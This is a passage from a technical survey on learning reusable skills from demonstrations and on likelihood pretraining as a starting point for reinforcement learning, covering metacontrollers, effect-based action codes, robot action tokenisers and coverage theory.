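Counting the training tasks suggests why. Suppose all sixteen are equally common. Naming the whole task once takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Naming three subgoals one after another, with codes that mean the same thing wherever they occur, takes 3 × 2 = 6 bits. If the base model can learn to unpack a 4-bit code into an entire demonstration, that solution has the lower information penalty. If the recordings had covered all 64 possible sequences of three subgoals, including repeats, both solutions would take 6 bits. Real codes are continuous and noisy, so this is only a rough guide, but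 it matches the four-demonstration example with an independent prior.

LOVE's compression term would have the same preference on these recordings, and only its cap of ten labels would stand in the way.

The frozen base model never learned to decode a sequence of subgoals from a single code. A single fixed matrix can apparently steer it towards one subgoal but not through three in sequence, so a metacontroller that switches only once predicts the later actions poorly.

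Freezing cannot lower the best achievable loss, because the co-trained version can represent everything the frozen version can by leaving the base model at its pretrained parameters. If co-training reached its optimum, the single switch scores at least as well as the subgoal skills, and the objective is either underspecified or misspecified. Otherwise, the optimizer failed to find the best solution. One test would be to start from a finished frozen solution and continue training both networks. If the subgoal switches disappeared while the loss kept falling, the objective would be the cause.

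The curves are based on fairly limited evidence. Each pretrained model has its own curve, and averaging them would hide the gap, so the team picked one model at random and trained ten metacontrollers on it at each α. They judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals. In the grid world, they also used a slightly different gate for this analysis because it gave a cleaner curve.

The collapse in the ant environment is better evidence about freezing than the grid-world result, because co-training for the ant began with the pretrained base model. In the grid world, both co-trained networks started from random parameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of freezing from that of pretraining. The co-trained base model in the grid world was also never trained to predict observations, because the metacontroller's loss leaves that term out.

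### Learning the test tasks

To use the skills on a new task, the researchers replaced the encoder, which requires future information, with a new policy that chooses codes based on past activations. They kept everything else fixed and rounded the gate's value to 0 or 1. The policy picks a code, the steered base model acts until the gate opens, and the policy picks again. They call this internal reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise.

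The pretrained model completes a test task about once in a million attempts when it chooses one action at a time, as one would expect of a good imitator on a task made up entirely of transitions it has never seen. If an agent instead chose one of the four subgoals at random each time, and every skill worked perfectly, it would get six in a row right about once in 4,096 attempts, and the four that the ant task requires about once in 256. Real codes are less reliable, but these figures show how much choosing subgoals independently can help.

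The team compared five methods, with 30 runs of each (three for each of ten pretrained models).

| Method | Base model | Switching | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | Pretrained, frozen | Learned | High success rate |
| Reinforcement learning on single actions | Pretrained, then adjusted by reward | None | Fails |
| Forced switching | Pretrained, frozen | New code at every step | Starts well but does not improve |
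| Co-training | Trained with the metacontroller | Learned | Stays close to zero |
| CompILE, adapted | Starts from pretrained parameters | At most four segments | Stays close to zero |

The published success rates for the ant are relative to the agent that produced the demonstrations, which completed the test task 70% of the time.

Forced switching separates two benefits of skills. Its early successes indicate that random changes to the activations explore better than random changes to the actions, but without codes that last, the agent could not turn those successes into a better policy. Kobayashi and colleagues give a mathematical reason for a simplified case with a single switch. When reward trains the policy through its individual actions, noise in the learning signal builds up with every time step and every dimension of the action. Using reward to train the choice of code directly avoids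 this build-up, although the signal also carries less detail about how to improve.

The comparison with CompILE is harder to interpret. The researchers adapted CompILE to their own architecture, and its encoder reads the raw observations instead of the base model's activations. Either difference could explain CompILE's failure, as could its prior over segment lengths. The researchers cite LOVE but did not test it.

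The skills were also unreliable before reinforcement learning. In one test with the ant, inserting a "go to blue" code partway through an episode raised the share of episodes that reached the blue cell from 23% to 36%. On a transition missing from the recordings, another code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. These improvements are more impressive because the codes came from random samples in other layouts, but most attempts still failed.

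The team used reward as well as the training loss to select the skills. For each method, they tried several learning rates and several settings of the skill-learning stage, including seven values of α for the metacontroller, and kept the combination whose agents did best on the test task, much as Fox and colleagues had done with DDO. The comparison is fair because they did this for every method.

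### Pretraining or freezing?

These results can be read as support for maximum likelihood. The base model was trained only to predict and had no latent skills in its design, yet its activations came to represent subgoals in a form that a simple matrix could use. On this reading, maximum likelihood can build useful abstractions, and skill learners should look for them inside a trained predictor instead of relying on the loss to create them. The results with labelled subgoals support this. Controllers generally worked better on new tasks when the base model had trained for longer, and putting some weight on predicting observations also helped. With very little such weight, some base models failed to learn a usable representation, though the team suspects that this is specific to their environment.

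The ant experiment shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Its base model had the useful representation when co-training began, but minimizing the loss did not preserve it. Freezing therefore accounts for part of the result, because it rules out solutions that the loss alone would allow. It is an inductive bias, like the number of segments in CompILE or the window length in OPAL.

However, freezing would achieve little without a good base model. A network that had learned nothing about subgoals would also limit what a fixed matrix can do, but there would be no reason to expect the behaviours within those limits to be useful skills. Most plausibly, pretraining determined which skills were easy to express, and freezing stopped the second stage from learning something else.

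Unlike in earlier settings, the designer here does not have to guess how long a skill lasts or how many a demonstration contains. The designer still chooses a gate that can hold a code in place, an independent prior over codes and a controller too simple to plan several subgoals ahead. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that controlling a frozen predictor is essential for discovering such skills. Their evidence supports this for their own loss and architecture, but it does not hold in general, since LOVE found reusable skills in a similar grid world without a pretrained model.

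### Small tasks and few replications

Both environments suit the method well. The subgoals are coloured cells that the agent can always see, the demonstrations consist only of trips between these cells, and the test tasks reuse the same subgoals. The authors advise caution about the size of the advantage because the setting is so controlled, and they leave larger models and tasks to future work.

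Random moves in the pretraining data did little harm to the base model's representation, but the metacontroller compressed the behaviour into codes more successfully when its own training data were cleaner. For the ant, the second stage therefore used each action's average value instead of a random sample around it. The grid-world demonstrations contained no random moves in either stage. Recordings of people or half-trained agents would usually be noisier, so noise is as much a concern here as it was for LOVE.

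There is little independent evidence. According to *metacontroller*, a record in the Ecosyste.ms catalogue of open-source software, an unofficial reimplementation began on 27 December 2025. The package's PyPI description, *metacontroller pytorch*, stated by May 2026 that a contributor had replicated the division into interpretable segments in BabyAI. It gives no figures and does not mention a comparison between frozen and co-trained models, the result that most needs replicating.

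Other work from 2026 addresses related problems in language models. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that adding the same vector to a model's activations throughout a chain of reasoning cannot suit every phase, since a direction that helps exploration may hinder checking. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with agents that write their subgoals as text and switch between them unstably. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) apply options to models that otherwise change their active subnetworks at nearly every token. In language models, as in the ant, a designer has to decide what should make a choice persist. But nobody has labelled the true subgoals of a chain of reasoning, so researchers cannot check the switches against them.

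## Coding actions by reconstruction or by effect

The metacontroller learned its codes by predicting recorded actions, like most of the skill learners discussed so far. This loss penalizes errors in every detail of a movement, whether or not the detail matters for a task. Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train codes to predict where a movement leads. To measure the difference, they changed how the codes were learned and kept the later stages of the system the same.

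### From runs of actions to codes

The agents learn only from recordings and must then reach whatever goal state they receive. Most tests take place in simulated mazes and use either a four-legged "ant" with eight controllable joints or a humanoid with 21. Training has three stages.

1. An encoder reads a chunk, meaning a run of consecutive actions, and turns it into one of K codes. A decoder receives the code and the current state and predicts the robot's position at the end of the chunk. A chunk has 25 actions for the ant and 80 for the humanoid, and K is 32 for both.
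2. A low-level controller learns to produce one action at a time from a code and the current state, by imitating the recordings.
3. A high-level policy learns to choose codes. In the simplest version it also imitates. It receives the current state and a goal, often a later state from the same recording, and predicts the code of the chunk that comes next.

The codes come from finite scalar quantisation. The encoder produces a few numbers, squeezes each into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few whole numbers. For the ant, it produces three numbers with 4, 4 and 2 possible values, which gives 32 codes. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through as if the rounding step were absent. The older alternative, vector quantisation, learns a table of code vectors and picks the one nearest the encoder's output, but training can leave much of the table unused.

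### Two likelihoods of different data

The rival first stage replaces the predicted position with the actions themselves. Its loss is the squared error ‖a − â‖², where a is the recorded chunk and â the decoder's reconstruction. This is a likelihood objective in another form. If the model treats each recorded action as its own prediction plus Gaussian noise with fixed variance σ², then

−log p(a | s, k) = ‖a − â‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

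so the smallest squared error gives the highest likelihood. The same holds for the effect loss, with the final position in place of the actions. Both losses maximise a likelihood, but of different data.

The choice of data matters because each code holds so little information. An ant's chunk contains 25 × 8 = 200 numbers, and one of 32 codes carries 5 bits. Encoding therefore discards most of the information in the chunk, and the loss determines what is kept.

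Suppose a chunk consists of two numbers. The first is +3 or −3, depending on which of the robot's legs move first. The second is +1 or −1, depending on the direction of travel, and it alone determines whether the robot ends up at +1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common, the current state does not help predict which one occurs, and only two codes are available to represent them.

| The two codes distinguish | Squared error in the actions | Squared error in the final position |
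|---|---|---|
| Which legs move first | 1 | 1 |
| Direction of travel | 9 | 0 |

Reconstruction clearly favours the codes for leg order, although a policy that chooses between them cannot control where the robot goes. With four codes, reconstruction could keep both distinctions and the problem would disappear. The effect loss would then be the underspecified objective, since it would not determine how to use the two spare codes.

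### What changes with the first stage

Kilic and colleagues compared their method with three variants. The first reconstructs the actions, the second predicts the robot's full state, including its joint angles and velocities, and the third predicts the position but codes single actions instead of chunks. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, averaged over five training runs. "Long" recordings follow long routes through the maze, while "stitch" recordings are short, so the agent has to join several of them to reach a distant goal.

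| Robot, maze, recordings | Effect | Full state | Single step | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium, long | 72 ± 2 | 27 ± 3 | 10 ± 1 | 21 ± 13 |
| Ant, large, long | 46 ± 4 | 19 ± 2 | 9 ± 2 | 15 ± 8 |
| Ant, giant, long | 4 ± 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant, medium, stitch | 60 ± 9 | 20 ± 3 | 49 ± 7 | 53 ± 8 |
| Ant, large, stitch | 16 ± 2 | 10 ± 0 | 11 ± 3 | 12 ± 5 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
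| Ant with images, medium, long | 93 ± 2 | – | 26 ± 6 | 16 ± 6 |
| Ant with images, medium, stitch | 78 ± 9 | – | 6 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 |
| Humanoid, medium, long | 16 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 |
| Humanoid, giant, long | 2 ± 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the long recordings without images, reconstruction codes did no better than no codes. A policy that imitated the raw actions reached 29% of goals in the medium ant maze and 8% in the medium humanoid maze, compared with 21% and 2% for reconstruction codes. On the stitch recordings, reconstruction codes scored higher than raw imitation, with 53% against 45% in the medium ant maze and 12% against 3% in the large ant maze.

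On the stitch recordings, the effect codes' advantage over reconstruction is statistically significant only when the ant sees images. The image results also come from a different high-level policy, which learns the value of each code. In the medium image maze with long recordings, effect codes reached 93% of goals with this policy and 20% with one that only imitates.

Nearly every method failed in the giant mazes. With the best of four high-level policies, effect codes reached 24% of goals in the giant humanoid maze and 13% in the giant ant maze. In the smaller mazes, two existing methods that choose intermediate states as subgoals often did better than any of the codes. They reached 89% and 94% of goals in the medium humanoid maze, where effect codes reached at most 53%. The codes did better in a large maze with images and in a puzzle with 16 buttons.

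### A definite optimum in the wrong place

To see what the codes stood for, Kilic and colleagues plotted how far and in which direction the robot moved during chunks that shared a code. Effect codes corresponded to distinct directions. The average movement for each reconstruction code was close to zero, so the choice of code was of little use for predicting where the robot would go. They attribute this to the reconstruction codes separating patterns of low-level action instead of outcomes, as in the invented example.

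On this account, the objective is misspecified because, with only 32 codes available, codes for joint movements give a lower reconstruction loss than codes for directions. Better training would only make the model learn codes for joint movements more reliably.

The second stage could provide a direct test, because each set of codes had its own controller. The controller's loss is the squared error in predicting the recorded actions from a code and the state. Larger errors with effect codes would confirm that the reconstruction objective ranks the more useful codes lower, while equal errors would suggest a tie. Kilic and colleagues do not report these losses.

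Misspecification explains some of the results less well. Judging by the spread of 13 points, the share of goals reached with reconstruction codes in the medium ant maze ranged from a few per cent to well over 30%, so the starting point of training probably matters too. Misspecification also doesn't explain why the same loss did much better on the stitch recordings, where the ant has the same joints. The reconstruction variant is a state-conditioned autoencoder. If this means its encoder received the state, that input may account for part of the gap, because adding the state to the effect method's encoder lowered one ant result from 83% to 57% and made it vary widely between runs.

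More codes might help reconstruction, as they do in the invented example. Kilic and colleagues varied the number of codes only for their own method, and it made little difference. The ant reached 75% of goals with 16 codes, 72% with 32 and 65% with 64.

### Choosing which effects count

Predicting effects was not enough by itself, since the full-state variant also does this and scored 27% in the medium ant maze, not much better than reconstruction. Joint angles and velocities greatly outnumber the two position coordinates, so the codes again represent details of the movement.

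The designer therefore has to say which features matter. For each task, Kilic and colleagues chose the variables that define success: the robot's position in the mazes, the colours of the buttons in the puzzle, and the state of the objects in the kitchen. In earlier methods, the designer guessed how long a skill lasts or how many skills there are. Here the designer still fixes the chunk length but also specifies what future tasks will be about, which is much more information. Kilic and colleagues acknowledge that the right features may be hard to choose when success is more complicated.

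The image tasks avoid this choice because the decoder predicts the whole future image. This works even though predicting the full state does not, probably because a change of position alters far more pixels than a bent leg does. If so, the camera view already gives position more weight than leg posture.

Codes for effects also discard the manner of a movement. Two routes to the same place may get the same code, even if one of them knocks over a glass. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) compared what outcomes and motion reveal about an action, using 27,271 recordings of a robot arm with written instructions. Classifiers were trained to identify the verb in the instruction, such as "push" or "fold". Images from before and after the action added 0.282 bits of information about the verb to what the motion revealed, while the motion added 0.059 bits to what the images revealed,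 so outcomes carried most but not all of the distinctive information.

### Action codes in robotics

Reconstruction is the usual way to learn action codes for robots. VQ-BeT codes a chunk of actions with several tables, each coding the error left by the one before. QueST uses the same quantiser as Kilic and colleagues but trains it to reconstruct actions. PRISE merges frequent sequences of codes, much as a text compressor does, and also uses predictions of the next state. LOKI, the method in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, adds the squared errors for the action and the next state, so the balance between movement and effect depends on the relative scale of the two errors.

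Videos without action labels show only the effects of actions. LAPA, a 2025 method for such videos, learns a code that helps predict a later frame from an earlier one. The code has to account for whatever changes between the frames, which may include a moving camera or a passer-by, so LAPA could share the weakness of full-state prediction. The robot also needs some recordings labelled with actions to learn how to carry out each code.

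Vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot commands, commonly generate actions as tokens, as a language model generates words. A simple tokeniser divides the range of each joint into 256 bins and writes one token per joint and time step. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, show that this fails when the robot issues many commands per second. Neighbouring tokens are then almost identical, and a model can reach a low prediction loss by copying the last one. As they raised the sampling rate on a toy curve-fitting task from 25 to 800 points per curve, the model eventually repeated its first value. They describe this as a poor local optimum, which makes it a failure of optimisation.

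The FAST tokeniser uses a fixed transform to express each joint's movements as a sum of slow and fast waves. It rounds the strength of each wave, which removes the insignificant ones, and then merges frequent combinations into tokens. Only the merging step is learned from data, and it loses no information. FAST is therefore not trained to minimise a reconstruction loss, although its designers still choose how coarsely to round.

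### Whether reconstruction error predicts success

Several groups tested in 2026 whether tokenisers with lower reconstruction error lead to better policies. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained 22 tokenisers and paired each with the same type of policy. High reconstruction error always led to poor policies, but low error only sometimes led to good ones. Within one group of tokenisers, higher error was correlated with more success on three tasks (rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.50).

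Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a policy often produces token sequences that appear in no demonstration. Reconstruction trains the decoder only on sequences from the encoder, so nothing in training limits how bad the action can be when the policy gets a token wrong. They therefore replaced some tokens with similar ones during training and required the decoder to recover the original action. They also changed the training updates, which made tokens easier to predict. Together, the changes raised the average success rate in simulation by 10 to 11 percentage points, excluding two tokenisers that had previously failed completely. The change to the updates increased reconstruction error by about 7%.

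In two smaller comparisons, too, the method with the lowest reconstruction error was not the most successful. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a wave transform like the one in FAST, a linear method (PCA) and a neural autoencoder. Li and colleagues compared two tokenisers trained with the same architecture and data. VQ-VAE only reconstructs actions, while SALT must also produce codes from which a frozen language model can recover the written instruction.

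| Comparison | Tokeniser | Reconstruction error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Wave transform | 0.0091 | 86.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | PCA | 0.0083 | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Autoencoder | 0.0053 | 82.7% |
| Li and colleagues | FAST | 0.113 | 31.2% |
| Li and colleagues | VQ-VAE | 0.080 | 42.7% |
| Li and colleagues | SALT | 0.088 | 71.9% |

The two comparisons measure error differently, so figures from one can't be compared with figures from the other. The ranking by Yang and colleagues is fragile because it comes from one training run, and PCA beat the wave transform in one of the three runs that included both. The gap between SALT and VQ-VAE is much larger, although each figure is based on 96 trials.

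Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ActionPiece* that accurate reconstruction helps predict success, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 55 evaluations. The correlation was 0.68 for a second measure, which checks whether the 32 chunks most similar to a given chunk keep the same order of similarity after decoding. The comparison may favour this measure because some of the tokenisers were trained to preserve that order.

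These findings are compatible. If success requires the error to be below some threshold, a collection with tokenisers on both sides of it will show a positive correlation, even if differences in error matter little among those below it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also describe such a threshold in *ActionCodec*, but add that fine manipulation needs high accuracy. In their tests, a policy learned faster when neighbouring chunks shared more tokens. After 500 training steps, it succeeded 33.4% of the time with a tokeniser for which neighbouring chunks shared 70% of their tokens, compared with 8.2% for a plain reconstruction tokeniser.

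The tokenisers also use far more bits than the codes in the maze experiments. Chen and colleagues use 56 bits for a chunk of eight actions in most of their tests, and so do Li and colleagues with VQ-VAE and SALT, while Kilic and colleagues use 5 bits for 25 actions. With 56 bits, many vocabularies reconstruct actions well enough and the loss barely distinguishes between them, which is close to underspecification. A 5-bit code trained to minimise the loss has to discard nearly everything, which can include information the task needs.

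### Copying poor demonstrations

Even a high-capacity code reproduces whatever behaviour is in the recordings. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Anakewat, Osa and Harada, 2026) points out that methods such as OPAL and SPiRL treat all segments alike, so noise and failed attempts take up part of the skill space. More recordings of the same quality would not help, because the likelihood objective rewards reproducing all the behaviour in the data, not just the good behaviour the user wants.

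Their method, QDOS, estimates how much better than expected each segment turned out. It then multiplies the segment's term in the action log-likelihood by a weight that grows exponentially with this estimate. A second term encourages different skills to produce different trajectories, so that the weighting does not reduce the skills to a single successful behaviour.

In a task where the ant pushes a ball to a goal, QDOS scored 80 ± 10, compared with 27 ± 31 for a similar method without the weighting or the diversity term. With a slightly lower weight on diversity, it scored 73 ± 31. In one kitchen task, QDOS scored 100 with the higher diversity weight and 83 ± 29 with the lower one, compared with 85 ± 13 for the other method. Each average comes from three runs, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the weighting from that of the diversity term.

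The weighting also requires rewards, which the demonstrations in most of the earlier cases lack. Coding actions by effect would not replace those rewards, because the effect of driving into a wall is as easy to predict as that of going through a door.

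## Imitation as preparation for reinforcement learning

QDOS uses rewards while it learns from the recordings, whereas developers of language models and robot policies commonly introduce them later. They first train a policy to imitate text or demonstrations by maximising likelihood, then improve it with further training, often reinforcement learning. They don't extract separate skills from the first stage, so the whole policy has to be reusable. Experiments with language models show that the policy with the better likelihood is not always the better starting point for further training.

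### Equal loss, unequal transfer

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in a hidden word from the words around it. They generated the text from known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach and compare models that had nearly reached it. In one comparison, they generated sentences from a random grammar and tested how well a simple classifier could predict hidden grammatical categories from each model's internal features.

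| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also tries to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the least useful features, because it stores the right probabilities without representing the grammar behind them. The other two models have the same architecture and almost the same loss. More text would not help the loss distinguish between them, since the researchers could already generate as much as they wanted.

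Liu and colleagues suggest that, among models with the same loss, flatter solutions do better on new tasks. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 8.0 on their measure of sharpness and had an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one scored 19.3 and had an accuracy of 50.2%. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the randomness of training on small batches moves a model towards flatter solutions once its loss has reached the minimum. This could explain why accuracy rose by a further 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets after the loss had converged.

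Their simplest example uses strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, from which the model must restore a missing one. Two artificial neurons can do this by counting, and a combination of many random neurons can give the same answers. They prove that the flattest solution has features that carry over to the new task of measuring the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets.

### Lower loss, worse fine-tuning

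A model can also improve in the first stage and end up worse after the second. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from different points in training. They fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a question-answering test, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It did no better than a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, although it had been the strongest of the three before fine-tuning.

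The public checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as amount of training. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, with a complete learning-rate schedule for every training length. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Early on, longer training still improved the noised models' predictions overall, but eventually it made them worse. In a simplified linear network, they trace the effect to features that the network learns one at a time and that fine-tuning can later distort.

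Pretraining performance is a misspecified proxy for someone who intends to fine-tune, because it ranks the two checkpoints in the wrong order. The checkpoints differed before fine-tuning, so the result is not a tie, and additional data made the outcome worse, so a shortage of data does not explain it. Smaller updates can delay the damage, but they also limit how well the model learns the new task.

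Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not test reinforcement learning. Their result is compatible with the earlier experiments, where extra training helped but the models had already converged, which models trained on web text rarely do.

### The tail that reinforcement learning depends on

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to strengthen, but the single-action policy produced almost none in the tasks with hidden subgoals. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, K independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1% and K = 16, this is about 15%.

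*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests this directly with sparse rewards. A model that had first learned the correct derivation from examples quickly reached about 85% exact answers, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. Researchers often measure which problems a model can solve by pass@K, the share of problems it solves at least once in K attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that models without reinforcement learning often catch up with those that have had it when K is large.

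Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a theory of what the first stage has to supply. Let π_D(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data, and π̂(y | x) the probability under the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

where the prompts and responses come from the data. It gives the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower values are better. If Cov₁₀₀ is 0.02, for example, then 2% of the responses are at least 100 times rarer under the model than in the data. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is what a model needs to succeed when it may make about N attempts and keep the best one. They assume that the data include good responses to the task in the first place.

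The coverage profile and the training loss both depend on X = log[π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x)]. The mean of X is the KL divergence between the data and the model. The cross-entropy, the average loss on the data, equals this divergence plus a constant, so maximum likelihood lowers the mean of X. The coverage profile is the tail of X, the probability that X is at least log N, and a low mean limits this tail.

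1. The average of e^(−X) over the data's responses is at most 1, because weighting π̂/π_D by π_D leaves only π̂, whose probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.
2. The mean of X is therefore at least the mean of X + e^(−X) − 1.
3. This last expression is never negative, and it exceeds log N − 1 whenever X is at least log N.
4. The divergence is therefore at least Cov_N × (log N − 1).

Rearranging gives the bound, for N greater than e:

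Cov_N ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂) / log(N/e).

With a divergence of 1 nat, at most 17% of the responses can be 1,000 times too rare. But divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. At 0.05 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 50 nats, and the bound is uninformative unless N exceeds e⁵¹.

Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose there are two possible responses, one with a probability of 1%, and 50 training examples. There is a 61% chance that the rare response never appears in the examples. Maximum likelihood then gives it a probability of zero, which makes both X for that response and the divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.01, however large N is. If the rare response does appear, the model gives it a probability of at least 2%, so the model no longer underestimates it. Chen and colleagues show that with n examples, the profile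 in such a two-response problem is, with high probability, at most on the order of 1/n.

### Why likelihood training tends to cover the data

The same pattern holds with many more than two responses. Suppose a model gives a share ε of the data's responses probabilities at least N times too low. About εn of n training examples will be such responses, and each lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log N compared with the true distribution. Gains on the other examples can offset only a limited amount of this loss, and the limit depends on how flexible the model is. With enough data, a model with poor coverage therefore cannot have the highest likelihood. The argument uses only the minimum penalty of log N per example, so it still holds if some penalties are enormous or infinite.

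From this, Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the coverage profile with two parts. The first shrinks as either n or log N grows, so the worst omissions tend to disappear first. The second accounts for responses that the training set is too small to reveal. Neither part depends directly on response length, but the divergence can depend on it heavily. Even for a model with one parameter, the divergence can be at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%, where H is the number of tokens in a response.

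An experiment with path-finding problems of three lengths agreed with the theory. The final divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed the same. A small share of the problems were too hard to learn, and these contributed a large part of the divergence but hardly affected coverage.

A model can have high cross-entropy on long responses and still produce useful ones often enough for reinforcement learning to build on them. This counts in favour of maximum likelihood and helps explain why a model trained only to predict text can be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

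The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the maximum-likelihood solution. For a simple class of models, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can give worse coverage as responses get longer, because some prompts produce much larger gradients than others. Rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length, so the dependence is a failure of optimisation.

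### When the average improves and the tail gets worse

Coverage can also get worse while the divergence is still falling. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that must find a path through a layered graph. Each graph has eight intermediate layers of four numbered nodes, most of them dead ends. Two of the layers offer a choice between an even and an odd node, which gives four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the demonstrator chooses the even node in even-numbered layers and the odd node in odd-numbered ones. In the other 10%, it does the opposite. The prompt contains enough information to work out which rule applies, but doing so is too hard for the model.

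A model that cannot tell the two kinds of graph apart must divide its probability between the two paths. The figures below are hand calculations for two ways of dividing it.

| Probability of the majority's path and the minority's path | Divergence | Cov₈ | Success in one attempt | Success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 95.7% |

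The second model has the lower divergence and does better with one attempt but worse with eight. Similarly, the trained model's coverage was best partway through training, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, and then worsened as the divergence continued to fall. Divergence and coverage predicted the model's success about equally well when it could make only a few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor when it could make many.

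The model saw new graphs in every batch of this stage, so it was not memorising a small dataset. Given what it could learn, the solution with the highest likelihood was not the best one for a user who can make eight attempts. For a model that could recognise the two rules, the highest-likelihood solution would also give perfect coverage, so whether the objective is misspecified depends partly on the limits of the model.

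One remedy is to choose a different checkpoint. Chen and colleagues compare every pair of checkpoints on held-out examples and count how often one gives an example at least N times the probability that the other does. They keep the checkpoint with the best worst-case result. In the graph experiment, the checkpoint chosen this way had higher pass@N than the one with the lowest divergence.

Another remedy changes the training itself. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) records the model's loss on each example before fine-tuning. At every training step, it leaves out the examples on which the loss has fallen most, so that training concentrates on responses to which the model still assigns low probability. The paper tests this on OLMo-3 7B with mathematics and programming problems.

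| Test | One attempt, standard | One attempt, TailSFT | 16 attempts, standard | 16 attempts, TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2025 (mathematics) | 3.7% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| OMEGA-500 (mathematics) | 6.6% | 6.5% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 53.0% | 51.4% | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 45.1% | 46.3% | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The largest gain with 16 attempts was 16.8 points, on another programming test. After the same reinforcement learning, models that started from TailSFT solved up to 3.9 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than models that started from standard fine-tuning. On MBPP+, TailSFT had better coverage, but choosing a checkpoint by first-attempt success before reinforcement learning would have favoured the standard model.

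### Actions that a few demonstrations leave out

In the two-response example, the model assigned zero probability to a response that occurs 1% of the time, yet its coverage profile still looked good. A good profile is reassuring if any typical response is enough for the task. But if the task requires the rare response, as with the emergency stop discussed earlier, reinforcement learning that samples from the model will never find it.

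Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, therefore use a stricter condition. A policy π covers the demonstrator's policy π_β with parameter γ if

π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_β(a | s)

for every action a in every state s at every time step. In the two-response example, γ is zero.

When the sets of states and actions are finite, behaviour cloning sets an action's probability in each state to the fraction of times the demonstrator took it there, so an action that never appears in that state gets a probability of zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can make later improvement impossible. They construct two environments that cannot be distinguished by running the cloned policy. With fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least an even chance that no policy restricted to the cloned policy's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's average reward. For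 ε = 0.001, the threshold is 50 demonstrations.

This failure comes from too little data. The cloned policy maximizes the likelihood of the recordings, and with enough of them it would match the demonstrator. Without rewards, no other method can guarantee much better performance before reinforcement learning begins.

Adding a little randomness to the policy in every state restores the missing actions, but it also changes the policy's behaviour in states where the demonstrator's choice is already clear. To keep the cloned policy's performance guarantee, the randomness must shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, which can leave the missing actions very rare.

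Wagenmaker and colleagues instead vary the randomness with the uncertainty about the demonstrator. They begin by treating all demonstrator policies as equally likely and then average over the policies that remain plausible given the recordings. If a state occurs T(s) times in the recordings, action a follows it T(s, a) times and there are A actions, the average is

(T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A).

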